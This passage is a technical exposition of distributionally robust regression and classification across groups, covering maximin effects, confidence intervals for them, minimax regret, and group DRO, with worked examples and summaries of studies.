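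Γ_gh = b_gᵀΣ_Q b_h.

Guo calls the result the covariate-shift maximin effect. The group coefficients stay the same for every target population, but the weights, and therefore the maximin effect, depend on Σ_Q. In the two-group example, suppose both predictors have variance one in the target population. If their correlation there is −0.5, the first group gets a weight of 1/2 and the effect is (1, 0.5). The effect is (1, 0) with no correlation and (1, −0.5) with a correlation of 0.5. The same training data can thus give the second predictor a positive, zero or negative maximin coefficient, so a predictor's maximin effect is meaningful only for a named target population.

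The approach assumes that the target's outcome model is a mixture of the groups' outcome models, which nobody can check without outcomes from the target. It also assumes that the linear model is correct within each group. If the linear model is only an approximation, the best-fitting coefficients in a group would change with the distribution of the predictors, and the b_g from the training data would no longer be right for the target.

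### Nonlinear models

The same argument works for regression functions of any shape. Wang and colleagues let each group have its own regression function f_g, which the user can estimate with random forests, boosting or neural networks. The robust model is Σ_g w_g f_g, with weights that minimise wᵀΓw for

Γ_gh = E_Q[f_g(X) f_h(X)],

where the expectation is over the target's predictors. The theorem needs a convex class of allowed functions that contains every f_g.

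Flexible methods make the weights harder to estimate, because errors in the fitted functions carry over to Γ. Suppose that f has a mean square of 1 in the target population and that a boosting method shrinks it to f̂ = 0.9f. The plug-in estimate of the corresponding entry of Γ is 0.81, which is 0.19 too low. Wang and colleagues estimate this error from the outcomes in the training data. The average of f̂(X)(f̂(X) − Y) estimates E[f̂(f̂ − f)], which is 0.9 · (−0.1) = −0.09. Subtracting this twice from 0.81, once for each factor of the product, gives 0.99. The remaining error of 0.01 is the product of two errors of 0.1, so it shrinks quickly as the fit improves.

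In general, they subtract one such term for group g and one for group h from each entry Γ_gh. They fit the functions on one half of each group's data and compute the correction on the other half, because a model's residuals are too small on the data it was fitted to. If the predictors are distributed differently in a group and the target, they also weight each observation by the density ratio, which is how much more common its predictor values are in the target than in the group. They have to estimate this ratio too, for instance by logistic regression. They show that a poor estimate of the ratio can cancel the benefit of the correction but does not make the convergence rate worse than it would be without the correction, as long as the error in the ratio stays bounded.

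In simulations with three groups, the corrected version estimated both the weights and the final model more accurately than the plug-in version, and the advantage grew with the sample size. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with pooled fitting, pooled fitting weighted towards the target's predictors, and a neural network trained to do well in its worst group. They used three to ten groups and scored each method by its smallest explained variance over all mixtures of the groups' outcome models. Their method scored best throughout, which is largely to be expected because it maximises this score and the simulated targets satisfy its assumptions. The results of both pooled methods changed markedly when one group supplied much more data than the others, even though one of them used the target's predictors. The comparison with the neural network also mixes a difference in training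 method with a difference in model type, because all the other methods used boosted trees.

Their test on air pollution in Beijing is more informative, because the mixture assumption was not guaranteed to hold there. They predicted the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) from the weather at 12 monitoring sites between 2013 and 2016. Five sites supplied training data and the other seven served as targets, whose outcomes were hidden until the evaluation. For each of the 16 combinations of year and season, they scored each method by its explained variance at the worst of the seven targets. The robust combination scored highest in 15 of them and slightly below the worst-group neural network in the winter of 2015. However, all 12 sites are in one city, so the test is only weak evidence about larger shifts.

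A few outcomes from the target can make the method less cautious. Wang and colleagues used them to estimate the mixture and then allowed only weights close to that estimate. In a simulation with 20 or 50 target observations whose outcomes were known, even the unrestricted robust model did much better than a model trained on those observations alone. With 100, the target-only model did better than the unrestricted robust model, but the robust model with restricted weights did better than both. Equal weights were wrong in this simulation, and keeping the weights close to equal gave worse results than leaving them unrestricted.

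Wang and colleagues interpret the weights as the importance of each training site for a given target. This describes their role in the combined model, but a large weight does not mean that the site resembles the target. In the two-group example, the second group gets two thirds of the weight because its coefficients are smaller, and the calculation uses no outcomes from the target.

### Classification

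*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles categorical outcomes by replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the true class. The method minimises the largest cross-entropy over all mixtures of the groups' outcome models, again with the target's predictors.

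Minimising the largest cross-entropy loss across groups is similar to finding the maximin effect. A model that gives each of K + 1 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of log(K + 1) in every group, so minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest improvement over this uninformed model. The model serves as the baseline, as predicting zero does in regression. The classifier is also conservative in a similar way, since most of the weight tends to go to the group with the smaller coefficients when two groups differ strongly in only a few coefficients.

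The closest-point formula does not carry over, because it depends on squared error. For a classifier with coefficients θ, the quantity to minimise over θ and maximise over the weights is

Σ_g w_g θᵀμ_g + S(θ).

μ_g is the negative of the average product of class membership and predictors under group g's outcome model, and S depends only on the target's predictors. Guo and colleagues estimate μ_g with a bias correction similar to the one for regression. They solve the problem with an algorithm that lowers the loss in θ while raising it in w. In each round, the algorithm takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to take the actual step from the original point, which reduces oscillation.

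The error of the estimate shrinks at the usual rate of √(d/n) if the groups are not too alike, where d is the number of predictors and n is the number of observations in the smallest group. In a simulation with two groups, the classifier had a lower worst-case loss than both pooled fitting and worst-group fitting without the target's predictors, whether the first group supplied 10% or 90% of the data.

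### Why the usual confidence intervals fail

A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This requires the estimate to be roughly normally distributed around the true value, and maximin estimates often are not.

An example with one predictor and two groups shows why. Suppose both groups have the same positive coefficient b, and each group's estimate is normal around b with standard error s. As long as both estimates are positive, the maximin estimate is the smaller of the two. On average it is too low by 0.56s, and its standard deviation is 0.83s. Even if this standard deviation is known exactly, the usual 95% interval covers b only 89% of the time. More data would not improve the coverage, because the bias and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

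Guo traces the problem to the weights and distinguishes two causes, the boundary and instability. The boundary matters because if the true weight of a group is zero or close to it, the estimated weight is exactly zero in many samples and positive in the rest, which is far from a normal distribution. Instability arises when the groups are nearly alike. The denominator in the formula for w_1 is the squared distance between the two groups' coefficients, so a small error in Γ can then move the weight all the way from 0 to 1. The weights matter even if the groups are alike, because the groups' estimates still differ by chance and the programme picks the combination nearest zero, which pulls the result towards zero. Both causes affect the one-predictor example.

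In Guo's simulations, neither the bootstrap nor subsampling gave valid confidence intervals when a weight was near the boundary or the groups were nearly alike.

The first confidence regions for maximin effects relied on conditions that exclude these cases. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, treat the magging estimate β̂ as a smooth function of the group coefficients and the Gram matrix. From the errors in these two ingredients they derive an approximate covariance matrix Ŵ for √n(β̂ − β). The region contains every β with

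(β̂ − β)ᵀŴ⁻¹(β̂ − β) ≤ τ/n,

where n is the number of observations per group and τ is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. It is an ellipsoid that should contain all p coefficients at once.

The smoothness holds if the weights are unique, at least two of them are positive, and no group with zero weight ties for the worst case. A group with zero weight ties if the maximin effect explains exactly as much variance in it as in the groups with positive weight. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that these conditions hold with probability one if the group coefficients come from a continuous distribution. But in a finite sample, a near tie causes much the same problems as an exact one.

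Even when the conditions hold, the regions can need a lot of data. One simulation had as many groups as predictors, and in each group a different predictor had a coefficient of one while the rest had zero. Over 1,000 runs, the nominal 95% regions had the following coverage:

| Predictors and groups | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
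| 20 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

With 80 groups, the last column stands for 320,000 observations in total.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also tested two designs that violated the uniqueness condition on the weights. In the first, all groups had the same coefficients. The regions covered the truth in nearly every run with at least 200 observations per group, but they could become arbitrarily large. In the second, coverage was mostly close to 100%, although it dropped to 82% in a few cases with three or five predictors. With 80 predictors and 100 observations per group, a bias towards zero reduced coverage to 0% in both designs.

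So their regions mostly cover too often in the difficult cases, whereas Guo found that normal intervals cover too rarely. The difference probably comes from the standard errors, because the estimated covariance matrix becomes very large when groups nearly coincide, which hides the bias. Guo used the true standard deviation, taken from 500 simulated data sets, so the bias remained visible.

### Resampling the weights and joining the intervals

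Guo's own procedure separates the uncertainty about the weights from the uncertainty about the group coefficients. If we knew the true weights, the maximin coefficient of a predictor would be a fixed weighted average of the group coefficients, and a normal interval for it would be valid. The procedure therefore tries many possible weight vectors:

1. Estimate Γ with a bias correction, and estimate the covariance matrix of its errors.
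2. Draw 500 random matrices around the estimate, with slightly more spread than the estimated errors have, and solve the quadratic programme for each one.
3. Discard draws in which any entry is implausibly far from the estimate.
4. For each remaining weight vector, treat the weights as known and compute a normal interval for the weighted average of the group coefficients.
5. Join all these intervals into one.

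With enough draws, the random error in at least one will almost cancel the estimation error in Γ. That draw's weights are nearly the true ones, so its interval is nearly valid. Nobody can tell which draw it is, but the joined interval contains the interval from every draw that remains. Guo compares this to fishing with a dense net in a small area known to contain fish.

However, the joined interval is longer. In the one-predictor example, the resampled weights would usually include both 0 and 1, so the joined interval would contain both groups' own intervals. It would exclude b only if both of those intervals did, which happens in 0.25% of samples. Its average length would be about 5.0s, compared with 3.2s for the interval that covers b only 89% of the time.

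Guo proves that the coverage is at least 95%, minus an allowance of at most one percentage point for the discarded draws, as the sample size grows and with enough draws. The interval length shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate unless some groups are nearly alike. The proof covers models with more predictors than observations, where the group fits are lasso estimates corrected for shrinkage. Each draw requires solving a problem with only as many unknowns as there are groups, so the procedure takes much less computation than refitting all the models on resampled data.

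The condition of "enough draws" may be hard to meet. In the theorem, the distance from the best draw to the truth shrinks like M^(−2/(L(L+1))) for M draws and L groups. Halving it takes 8 times as many draws with two groups and about 33,000 times as many with five. The theorem therefore does little to justify 500 draws for more than a few groups. The simulations offer better support, and in practice the joined interval probably covers the truth in large part because it is wide.

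Guo tested the intervals in ten simulated settings, some easy and some difficult. The comparison is again with the normal interval that uses the true standard deviation, and the table gives results for three of the ten settings.

| Setting | Coverage, normal | Coverage, joined | Length, joined relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary and unstable | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Near the boundary only | 0.76 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
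| Neither | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.35 |

Across the nine difficult settings, the normal intervals covered the truth in 70% to 85% of runs, and the joined intervals did so in about 96% to 99%. The joined intervals were up to twice as long. In the easy setting they were 35% longer for no real benefit, since the normal intervals already had almost the right coverage. In a further group of settings, coverage was off by an average of 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points, mostly because it was too high. Guo also tested a version of the procedure that assumes the predictors have the same distribution everywhere. Its coverage fell below 95% when the target's predictors had a different distribution.

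Guo and colleagues adapted the idea to classification by drawing random versions of the vectors μ_g. They again simulated both kinds of difficulty. Normal and bootstrap intervals lost coverage as the differences between the groups grew but stayed confined to a few coefficients, and also as the groups became more alike. The joined intervals kept their coverage in both cases and were about as long as those of a benchmark that uses the true bias, which is unknown in practice. In one setting, the 500 draws took about 20 seconds.

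### The ridge option

If two groups have exactly the same coefficients, the weights are not unique and Guo's theorem does not apply. For this case, and for groups that are nearly alike, Guo adds a ridge penalty to the quadratic programme:

minimise wᵀΓw + δ Σ_g w_g².

The penalty pulls the weights towards equality and makes them unique for any δ > 0. With two groups, it adds 2δ to the denominator of the formula for w_1, which keeps that denominator away from zero.

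The result differs from the maximin effect and has a somewhat weaker guarantee. In the two-group example, δ = 1 raises the first group's weight from 1/3 to 4/11, which changes the coefficients to (1, 0.09) and lowers the smallest explained variance from 1 to 0.81. Guo proves that this drop is at most 2δ(max_g w_g − Σ_g w_g²), which is 0.20 here. As δ grows, the solution approaches the plain average of the group coefficients, and the guarantee can disappear.

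The weights can become much more stable in return. Guo measures instability by how far the weights move across the draws relative to how far Γ moves, and calls the problem unstable when this ratio is 0.5 or more. In a simulation where two groups had coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 for one predictor and the same coefficients for all the others, the ratio was 5.5 without a penalty and 0.07 with δ = 1. With δ = 2, the confidence intervals were about half as long as without a penalty. But these intervals are for the ridge version of the effect and may not cover the maximin effect itself.

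### What a significant maximin effect means

Guo applied the procedure to data on 1,008 yeast offspring from a cross between a laboratory strain and a wine strain. The predictors are 4,410 genetic variants, the outcome is colony size, and the groups are five growth media, including ethanol and lactose. Guo examined ten variants chosen in advance.

Four of them had effects of the same or nearly the same sign in all five media. The variant in the gene KRE33 had the clearest maximin effect, and the other three became significant with larger values of δ. Three more variants had a clear effect in one or two media but an opposite or negligible effect elsewhere, and their maximin effects were not significant. The last three had no significant effect in any medium or in the combination. Yeast cannot live without KRE33, which fits the result. But the true effects are unknown, so the example cannot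 show whether the intervals have the right coverage. The formula for the standard errors also treats the noise in different groups as independent, although the same offspring appear to have grown in all five media.

Guo takes a significant maximin coefficient to indicate that a predictor's effect has the same direction in every environment. The yeast results fit this interpretation, but a non-zero coefficient does not prove a common sign, as the earlier example of groups with coefficients (1, 3) and (3, −1) showed. Claiming a common direction also requires checking the separate intervals for each group, which Guo reports for the yeast data.

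A significant effect is at best evidence of a stable association. Guo suggests that such an effect "might have some causal interpretation" and that the genes deserve further study, but stability across the observed groups is weak evidence for a cause. Suppose that X1 → Y → X2, where Y is a disease and X2 is a blood marker that the disease raises. The least squares coefficients for X1 and X2 are (1/11, 10/11) in one training environment and (1/21, 20/21) in the other, so every weighted average of them gives the marker a coefficient of at least 10/11. The marker would therefore have a large and significant maximin effect for any target population, although changing it would not affect the disease. In the yeast cross, a variant may likewise have a significant effect only because it tends to be inherited with a neighbouring causal variant.

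Guo also gives confidence intervals for weighted sums of maximin coefficients. These are useful in maximin-projection learning, a method from Shi and colleagues, cited by Guo, that derives a single treatment rule from groups of patients who respond differently. The maximin coefficients β describe how the benefit of a treatment depends on a patient's characteristics x, and the sign of xᵀβ helps decide whether to treat the patient. The data determine that sign, at the chosen confidence level, if the interval for xᵀβ excludes zero.

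A clear sign does not guarantee that the treatment helps the individual patient. If the benefit had coefficients (1, 2) in one group and (1, −1) in the other, and the characteristics were uncorrelated, the rule would use (1, 0) and treat everyone whose first characteristic is positive. A patient with characteristics (1, −1) would gain 2 from the treatment in the second group but lose 1 in the first.

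## Minimising the largest error or the largest regret

The maximin effect compares a predictor with one that always predicts zero. Two other objectives have no such fixed baseline: minimising the largest risk, which the machine-learning literature calls group distributionally robust optimisation, and minimising the largest regret.

### The two-group example with equal and unequal noise

The groups again have coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −1) and an identity Gram matrix. A first coefficient other than 1 would add the same amount to the risk in both groups, so the best predictor has the form (1, c). With noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², its risks are

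(2 − c)² + σ₁² in the first group and (c + 1)² + σ₂² in the second.

As c rises from −1 to 2, the risk falls in the first group and rises in the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, if they cross in that range. With a noise variance of 1 in both groups, the condition is (2 − c)² = (c + 1)², or 4 − 4c = 1 + 2c, which gives c = 0.5. The predictor (1, 0.5) has a risk of 3.25 in each group, while the maximin effect (1, 0) has risks of 5 and 2. Regret leaves out the noise terms, so it gives the same equation and solution, with a regret of 2.25 in each group.

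Suppose that the noise variance in the second group is 11. Setting the risks equal gives 5 − 4c = 12 + 2c, so c = −7/6, which is outside the range. At c = −1, the risk is 11 in the second group and 10 in the first. No predictor can have a risk below 11 in the second group, so that group's own coefficient vector, (1, −1), minimises the largest error.

The regret solution stays at (1, 0.5), where the risks are now 3.25 and 13.25. Minimising the largest error instead lowers the second group's risk by 17% but raises the first group's from 3.25 to 10, which is worse than the risk of 6 from always predicting zero.

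For two groups, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the weight of the first group in the largest-error solution:

w₁ = 1/2 + (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2D),

cut off at 0 and 1. D is the mean squared difference between the two groups' regression functions, which is 9 in the example. (Their corollary omits the 2 in the denominator, but their general result implies it.) The noisier group takes over completely once its noise variance exceeds the other group's by D or more. Freni and colleagues give the condition for any number of groups with the same distribution of predictors. The noisiest group dominates if its noise variance is at least as large as the risk that its own regression function has in every other group.

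### Where the three solutions lie

Mo and colleagues show that if the groups share a Gram matrix, the regret solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all their coefficient vectors. The Gram matrix determines the distances, as it does for the maximin effect. Only groups on the surface of the ball affect the solution, and there are at least two of them unless all groups have the same coefficients. A single group therefore can't determine the regret solution by itself, the way a noisy group can determine the largest-error solution.

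The weights come from a game like Wald's. An opponent chooses group weights w_g, and the statistician replies with the predictor that has the smallest average regret under those weights. This predictor is the weighted average of the group coefficients b_g, and its average regret is

Σ_g w_g Γ_gg − wᵀΓw,

where Γ_gh = b_gᵀΣb_h, as in magging. The expression is the weighted variance of the groups' predictions around their common average, and the opponent picks the weights that make it largest. In the example it equals 9w₁(1 − w₁), which peaks at w₁ = 1/2 with a value of 2.25. For the largest error, the opponent also collects the average noise. With noise variances of 1 and 11, the total is 11 − w₁ − 9w₁², which is largest at w₁ = 0.

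If the Gram matrices differ, the solution is still the least squares fit to a population in which the groups have the opponent's weights instead of their actual sizes, but it is no longer an average of the group coefficients. All three objectives therefore amount to pooled least squares with different group weights.

The next table shows how the solutions respond to noise and to additional groups. The last two columns assume equal noise.

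| Objective | Noise 1 and 1 | Noise 1 and 11 | Extra group (0, 0) | Extra group (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | (1, 0.5) | (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) | (5.5, 9.5) |
| Largest regret | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (5.5, 9.5) |
| Smallest explained variance | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Neither of Mo and colleagues' objections to the maximin effect applies to the regret solution. Adding the group (0, 0) doesn't change the regret solution in this example, because the origin already lies inside the ball. When all the groups' coefficients shift by the same amount, the regret solution always shifts by that amount too.

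But the last column favours the maximin effect. The group (10, 20) pulls the regret solution halfway towards itself, to a point where the regret is 130.5 in two of the three groups. If that group is a data error, or so small that its coefficients are mostly noise, the regret solution is badly wrong for the other groups.

### From observed environments to mixtures

For every predictor, the worst case over the observed environments equals the worst case over all their mixtures, whether the score is risk, explained variance or regret. For risk and explained variance, this holds because the score in a mixture is a weighted average of the scores in its environments. Freni and colleagues prove it for regret, even when the environments differ in their covariates, regression functions and noise.

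The argument for regret takes one more step, because the best predictor depends on the mixture. The lowest risk in a mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest risks in the separate environments, because a single predictor must be used for all of them. Regret is risk minus this lowest risk, so a predictor's regret in the mixture is at most the weighted average of its regrets in the separate environments. It can be much less. In an equal mixture of the two example groups, the best linear predictor is (1, 0.5), which has zero regret in the mixture but a regret of 2.25 in each group.

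A new hospital need not be a mixture in this sense. The outcomes of all its patients might follow the coefficients (1, 0.5), whereas outcomes in the half-and-half mixture follow (1, 2) for half the patients and (1, −1) for the rest. The regression function is the same in both cases, but with a noise variance of 1, the predictor (1, 0.5) has a risk of 1 in the new hospital and 3.25 in the mixture.

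Proposition 6 of Freni and colleagues extends the guarantee to such environments when the predictors have the same distribution in all of them. The result for squared error also requires equal noise, while the result for regret requires the allowed prediction functions to include all weighted averages of the observed regression functions.

In the proof, each score is a function of the weights. Explained variance is linear in them, and regret, the mean squared distance between the predictor and the new regression function, is convex. A linear or convex function of the weights reaches its maximum at a corner, where one observed environment has all the weight. Squared error is regret plus noise, and a new environment can be noisier than all the old ones. With noise variances of 1 and 11, the predictor (1, −1) has a largest observed risk of 11, but its risk would be 20 in a new hospital with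 coefficients (1, −1) and a noise variance of 20.

The condition on the predictors matters for all three scores. Suppose the new hospital has the first group's coefficients, (1, 2), but the second predictor has a variance of 4 there instead of 1. The regret of (1, 0.5) is then 1.5² · 4 = 9, four times its regret in the first group. Data on the new hospital's predictors would solve this particular problem, as they do for the maximin effect.

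### The case for regret

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) argue for it with a small example about noise. The task is to predict a number drawn from one of two distributions. One always gives 0.1, and the other is a fair coin with values 0 and 1. The only allowed predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

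The prediction 0.3 has a mean squared error of 0.04 on the distribution without noise and 0.29 on the coin. The prediction 0.6 has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the largest error selects 0.6, whose error is 0.03 lower on the coin but 0.21 higher on the distribution without noise. Relative to the better of the two predictions on each distribution, the largest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3, so minimising the largest regret selects 0.3. Choosing 0.3 seems right, since most of the error on the coin is unavoidable.

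The argument is stronger for treatment effects, where the noise cannot be measured. In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2024) use studies from several sites to predict how much a person would gain from a treatment. The gain is the difference between the person's outcomes with and without the treatment. Nobody observes both outcomes, so the data generally do not determine how much the gain varies among people with the same characteristics. The squared error includes this variance, so the largest squared error across sites is unknown too.

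Regret subtracts the unknown variance, leaving the mean squared distance between the predicted and true average gain for people with given characteristics. Each site can estimate its own average gains if, among people with the same characteristics, treatment is as good as random and everyone has some chance of receiving either option. The method then combines the sites' models with the weights described above, computed using the target population's predictors. If the sites' models differ in only one coefficient, the combined model sets that coefficient to the midpoint between its highest and lowest values across sites.

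In simulations with ten sites and 5,000 people in total, the regret-minimising combination had a smaller worst-site error than either the pooled model or the maximin combination. It was sometimes less accurate at sites whose effects lay between the extremes. The pooled model's results depended heavily on which site was largest. The maximin combination was stable but too close to zero, and it had the largest errors when Zhang, Huang and Imai varied the site sizes. It is not surprising that the regret method did best, since the comparison used the score it minimises. The size of the maximin combination's errors is more informative, because it shows how much shrinking towards zero reduces accuracy when zero is a poor default.

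The advantage of regret extends beyond mixtures. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study least squares with a single training distribution and a target anywhere within a given Wasserstein distance of it. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For very small shifts, minimising the worst-case risk gives regret of the best possible order. For larger shifts, its regret can exceed that order by a factor that grows with the number of predictors, while minimising the worst-case regret still achieves it.

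### Kidney transplants at 100 centres

Mo and colleagues tested all the objectives on records of 41,799 kidney transplants from 100 US centres, with 210 to 1,255 patients per centre. The outcome was the time until the transplant failed or the patient died. The predictors included age, body mass index, time on dialysis and donor characteristics. In each of 30 repetitions, they set aside 100 random patients per centre for testing and fitted the models to the rest.

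On these data the four methods had similar worst-centre regrets, with pooled least squares doing slightly better. Larger differences appeared only after Mo and colleagues altered the outcomes at the centre with the largest sum of residuals. When they added noise there, the regret of the largest-error fit rose much faster than that of the other methods. When they changed the centre's coefficients by up to 0.40 each, the pooled and maximin fits became considerably worse. The regret fit did about as well as the best of the other methods, or better, under every alteration.

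The unaltered data therefore give no reason to prefer minimising the largest regret to pooling. The alterations show how each method fails, but they are the kinds of change already known from theory to be harmful. The worst-centre regret is also a noisy measure, since it is the largest of 100 estimates, each based on 100 patients. The models could not guide the allocation of kidneys in their current form, because the study included only patients whose transplant eventually failed, which no doctor can know at the time of the operation.

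### What regret costs

Computing a regret requires the lowest possible risk in each environment, which is unknown. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) fit a separate model in each environment, estimate its risk on fresh data, and then solve the joint problem after subtracting these estimates from the risks. This takes three times as many observations as the joint problem alone, but the number needed grows at the same rate with the number of environments and the desired accuracy. They also give a version that alternates between the steps, so that a usable model is available at any time. Its running estimates of the lowest risks bias the updates of the environment weights, but the bias shrinks fast enough to keep the convergence rate nearly optimal.

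In small environments, estimation error can make the regret depend on the noise again. Suppose we estimate the lowest risk by the training error of a least squares fit with p predictors and n observations. The fit adapts to the noise, so its training error is too low, and the estimated regret of any fixed predictor is too high by σ²p/n on average. With 20 predictors, 100 observations and a noise variance of 11, the excess is 2.2, about as much as the regret in the two-group example. The regret solution is independent of the noise only when every environment has plenty of data. The error bound of Mo and colleagues likewise depends on the size of the smallest group.

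A predictor can also have low regret but high error. Agarwal and Zhang show this with an example of three predictors and two environments. The table uses their numbers, with their arbitrarily small ε set to 0.01.

| Predictor | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimising the largest regret selects B, whose error is 0.01 lower than C's in the first environment and 0.50 higher in the second. Minimising the largest error selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

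Neither criterion would select A, but A determines whether minimising the largest regret selects B or C, because regret in the first environment is measured against A's error of zero. Without A, the largest regret of B is still 0.50, while that of C falls to 0.01, so C is selected. The regret solution therefore depends on the list of allowed predictors, including ones that nobody would use. This is a serious weakness if the list is arbitrary, but it matters less if the list contains all linear predictors or if A represents a model that people in the first environment could have had.

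Prior knowledge about the future mixture is also harder to use when minimising the largest regret. For the maximin effect, restricting the mixing weights to any convex set still leaves a quadratic programme, and Wang and colleagues show that the same holds for the largest error. They show that the regret problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. It remains manageable if linear inequalities define the set, because one can then treat the corners of the set as groups. If the first example group makes up at least half of the population, the corners are (1, 0.5) and (1, 2), and the regret solution is (1, 1.25).

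A related problem arises if the allowed mixtures form a small ball around a prior guess, with distances measured between predictions. The regret solution is then the guess itself, whatever the radius of the ball, so a user who widens the ball because they are less sure of the guess gets the same model.

### Which score to use

The largest error is the natural objective to minimise when the harm depends on the size of the error and not on whether a better model could have avoided it. For example, an error in predicting a drug dose is as dangerous to a patient in a noisy group as to one in a predictable group. But one noisy group can determine the whole solution, so it is worth checking for this before relying on the result. If this happens, better measurements in that group may reduce the largest error more than any choice of coefficients.

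Maximising the smallest improvement over an existing default suits someone who must not do worse than that default. If the default is to predict zero, this gives the maximin effect. The regret solution can do worse than predicting zero, as (1, 0.5) does in the second group of the example, where its explained variance is −0.25. Mo and colleagues show that, when the groups share a Gram matrix, the smallest explained variance of the regret solution is below the maximin value by at most the minimax regret. In the example the shortfall is 1.25 and the limit is 2.25. The regret solution therefore beats predicting zero in every group if the groups are similar enough for the minimax regret to be smaller than the maximin value.

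Fairness between groups can be a reason to minimise either the largest error or the largest regret, depending on what people regard as unfair. With noise variances of 1 and 11, the regret solution raises each group's error by 2.25 compared with a model of its own, giving errors of 3.25 and 13.25. The largest-error solution gives more equal errors of 10 and 11, but the first group's error would be 9 lower with its own model. Minimising regret seems the better choice if fairness means that no group should lose much accuracy by sharing a model. Minimising the largest error comes closer to fairness if the aim is to prevent one group from having much larger errors than another. The choice matters little when the groups are about equally noisy, since the two solutions then nearly coincide.

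### Outside the mixtures

None of the three objectives gives a guarantee for environments outside the mixtures, apart from the weighted averages of regression functions that Proposition 6 adds. Suppose that the effect of the first predictor is reversed in a new hospital, which has coefficients (−1, 0). The maximin effect (1, 0) has an explained variance of −3 there. The predictor (1, 0.5) has a regret of 4.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. There was no sign of this reversal in the two original groups, because the first predictor had the same effect in both.

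Observing more groups helps if they are typical of future groups. Mo and colleagues treat the observed groups as random draws from a larger population of groups and bound the largest regret over that population. The bound holds only if every possible group is reasonably likely to have a close match among the observed ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the part of the error that comes from unseen groups shrinks like K^(−1/α), where K is the number of observed groups and α is roughly the number of directions in which groups vary. If the groups' coefficients vary smoothly in ten directions, halving this part of the error takes about 1,000 times as many groups.

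In practice there may be only a few environments. Zhang, Huang and Imai apply their method to microcredit experiments in Morocco, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Mongolia. In Bosnia the lender gave loans to people it would otherwise have narrowly rejected, while other experiments opened new branches in randomly chosen communities. The guarantee extends to a fifth country only if the effects of credit there are a weighted average of the effects in these four. With so few countries and such different treatments, the data can hardly support that assumption, and changing the score would not make it more plausible. Protecting against larger changes requires assumptions about how the changes arise, such as those behind causal regularisation.

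## Algorithms for neural networks and random forests

For a linear model and a handful of groups, a standard solver finds the smallest possible largest error directly. Neural networks learn from a few examples at a time, and their loss is not a convex function of their parameters, so they need a different method. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave one in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, their paper on group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each of m groups. The weights start out equal, and training repeats three steps:

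1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on this example, by a step proportional to q_g.

A group's weight relative to the other groups therefore grows exponentially with its accumulated loss. In the earlier two-group example, the coefficients are (1, 2) and (1, −1) and the noise variance is 1 in both groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation here uses each group's exact risk instead of single examples, and both step sizes are 0.1. At the pooled fit (1, 1.25), the risks are 1.56 and 6.06. The first round changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.39 and 0.61 and lowers the second coefficient to 1.03. After eight rounds, that coefficient has fallen to 0.16, below its value of 0.5 in the largest-error solution.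 It then rises and eventually settles at 0.5, where the weights are equal again.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound how far the largest risk can be above its minimum after T steps, if one averages the parameters over all steps. In expectation the excess is at most

2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T),

where the three constants B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ limit the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the error takes four times as many steps, and so, roughly, does doubling the number of groups. The bound does not apply to neural networks, but the algorithm ran stably on them and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier version put its weight on whichever group currently had the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

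Fixed weights would be simpler, and if the loss is convex, some set of them gives the model that minimises the largest loss, but finding them means solving the original problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. The best parameter value has a largest loss of 0.6, but every weighted average of the two losses is lowest at some other value, where the largest loss is 1.0.

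### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks, each with a misleading clue. They made the Waterbirds data by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. Most water birds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. Each group is one combination of correct answer and clue.

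The table gives the percentage of test examples that each network classified correctly. "Pooled" means ordinary training on the average loss.

| Data and training | Average, pooled | Average, group DRO | Worst group, pooled | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
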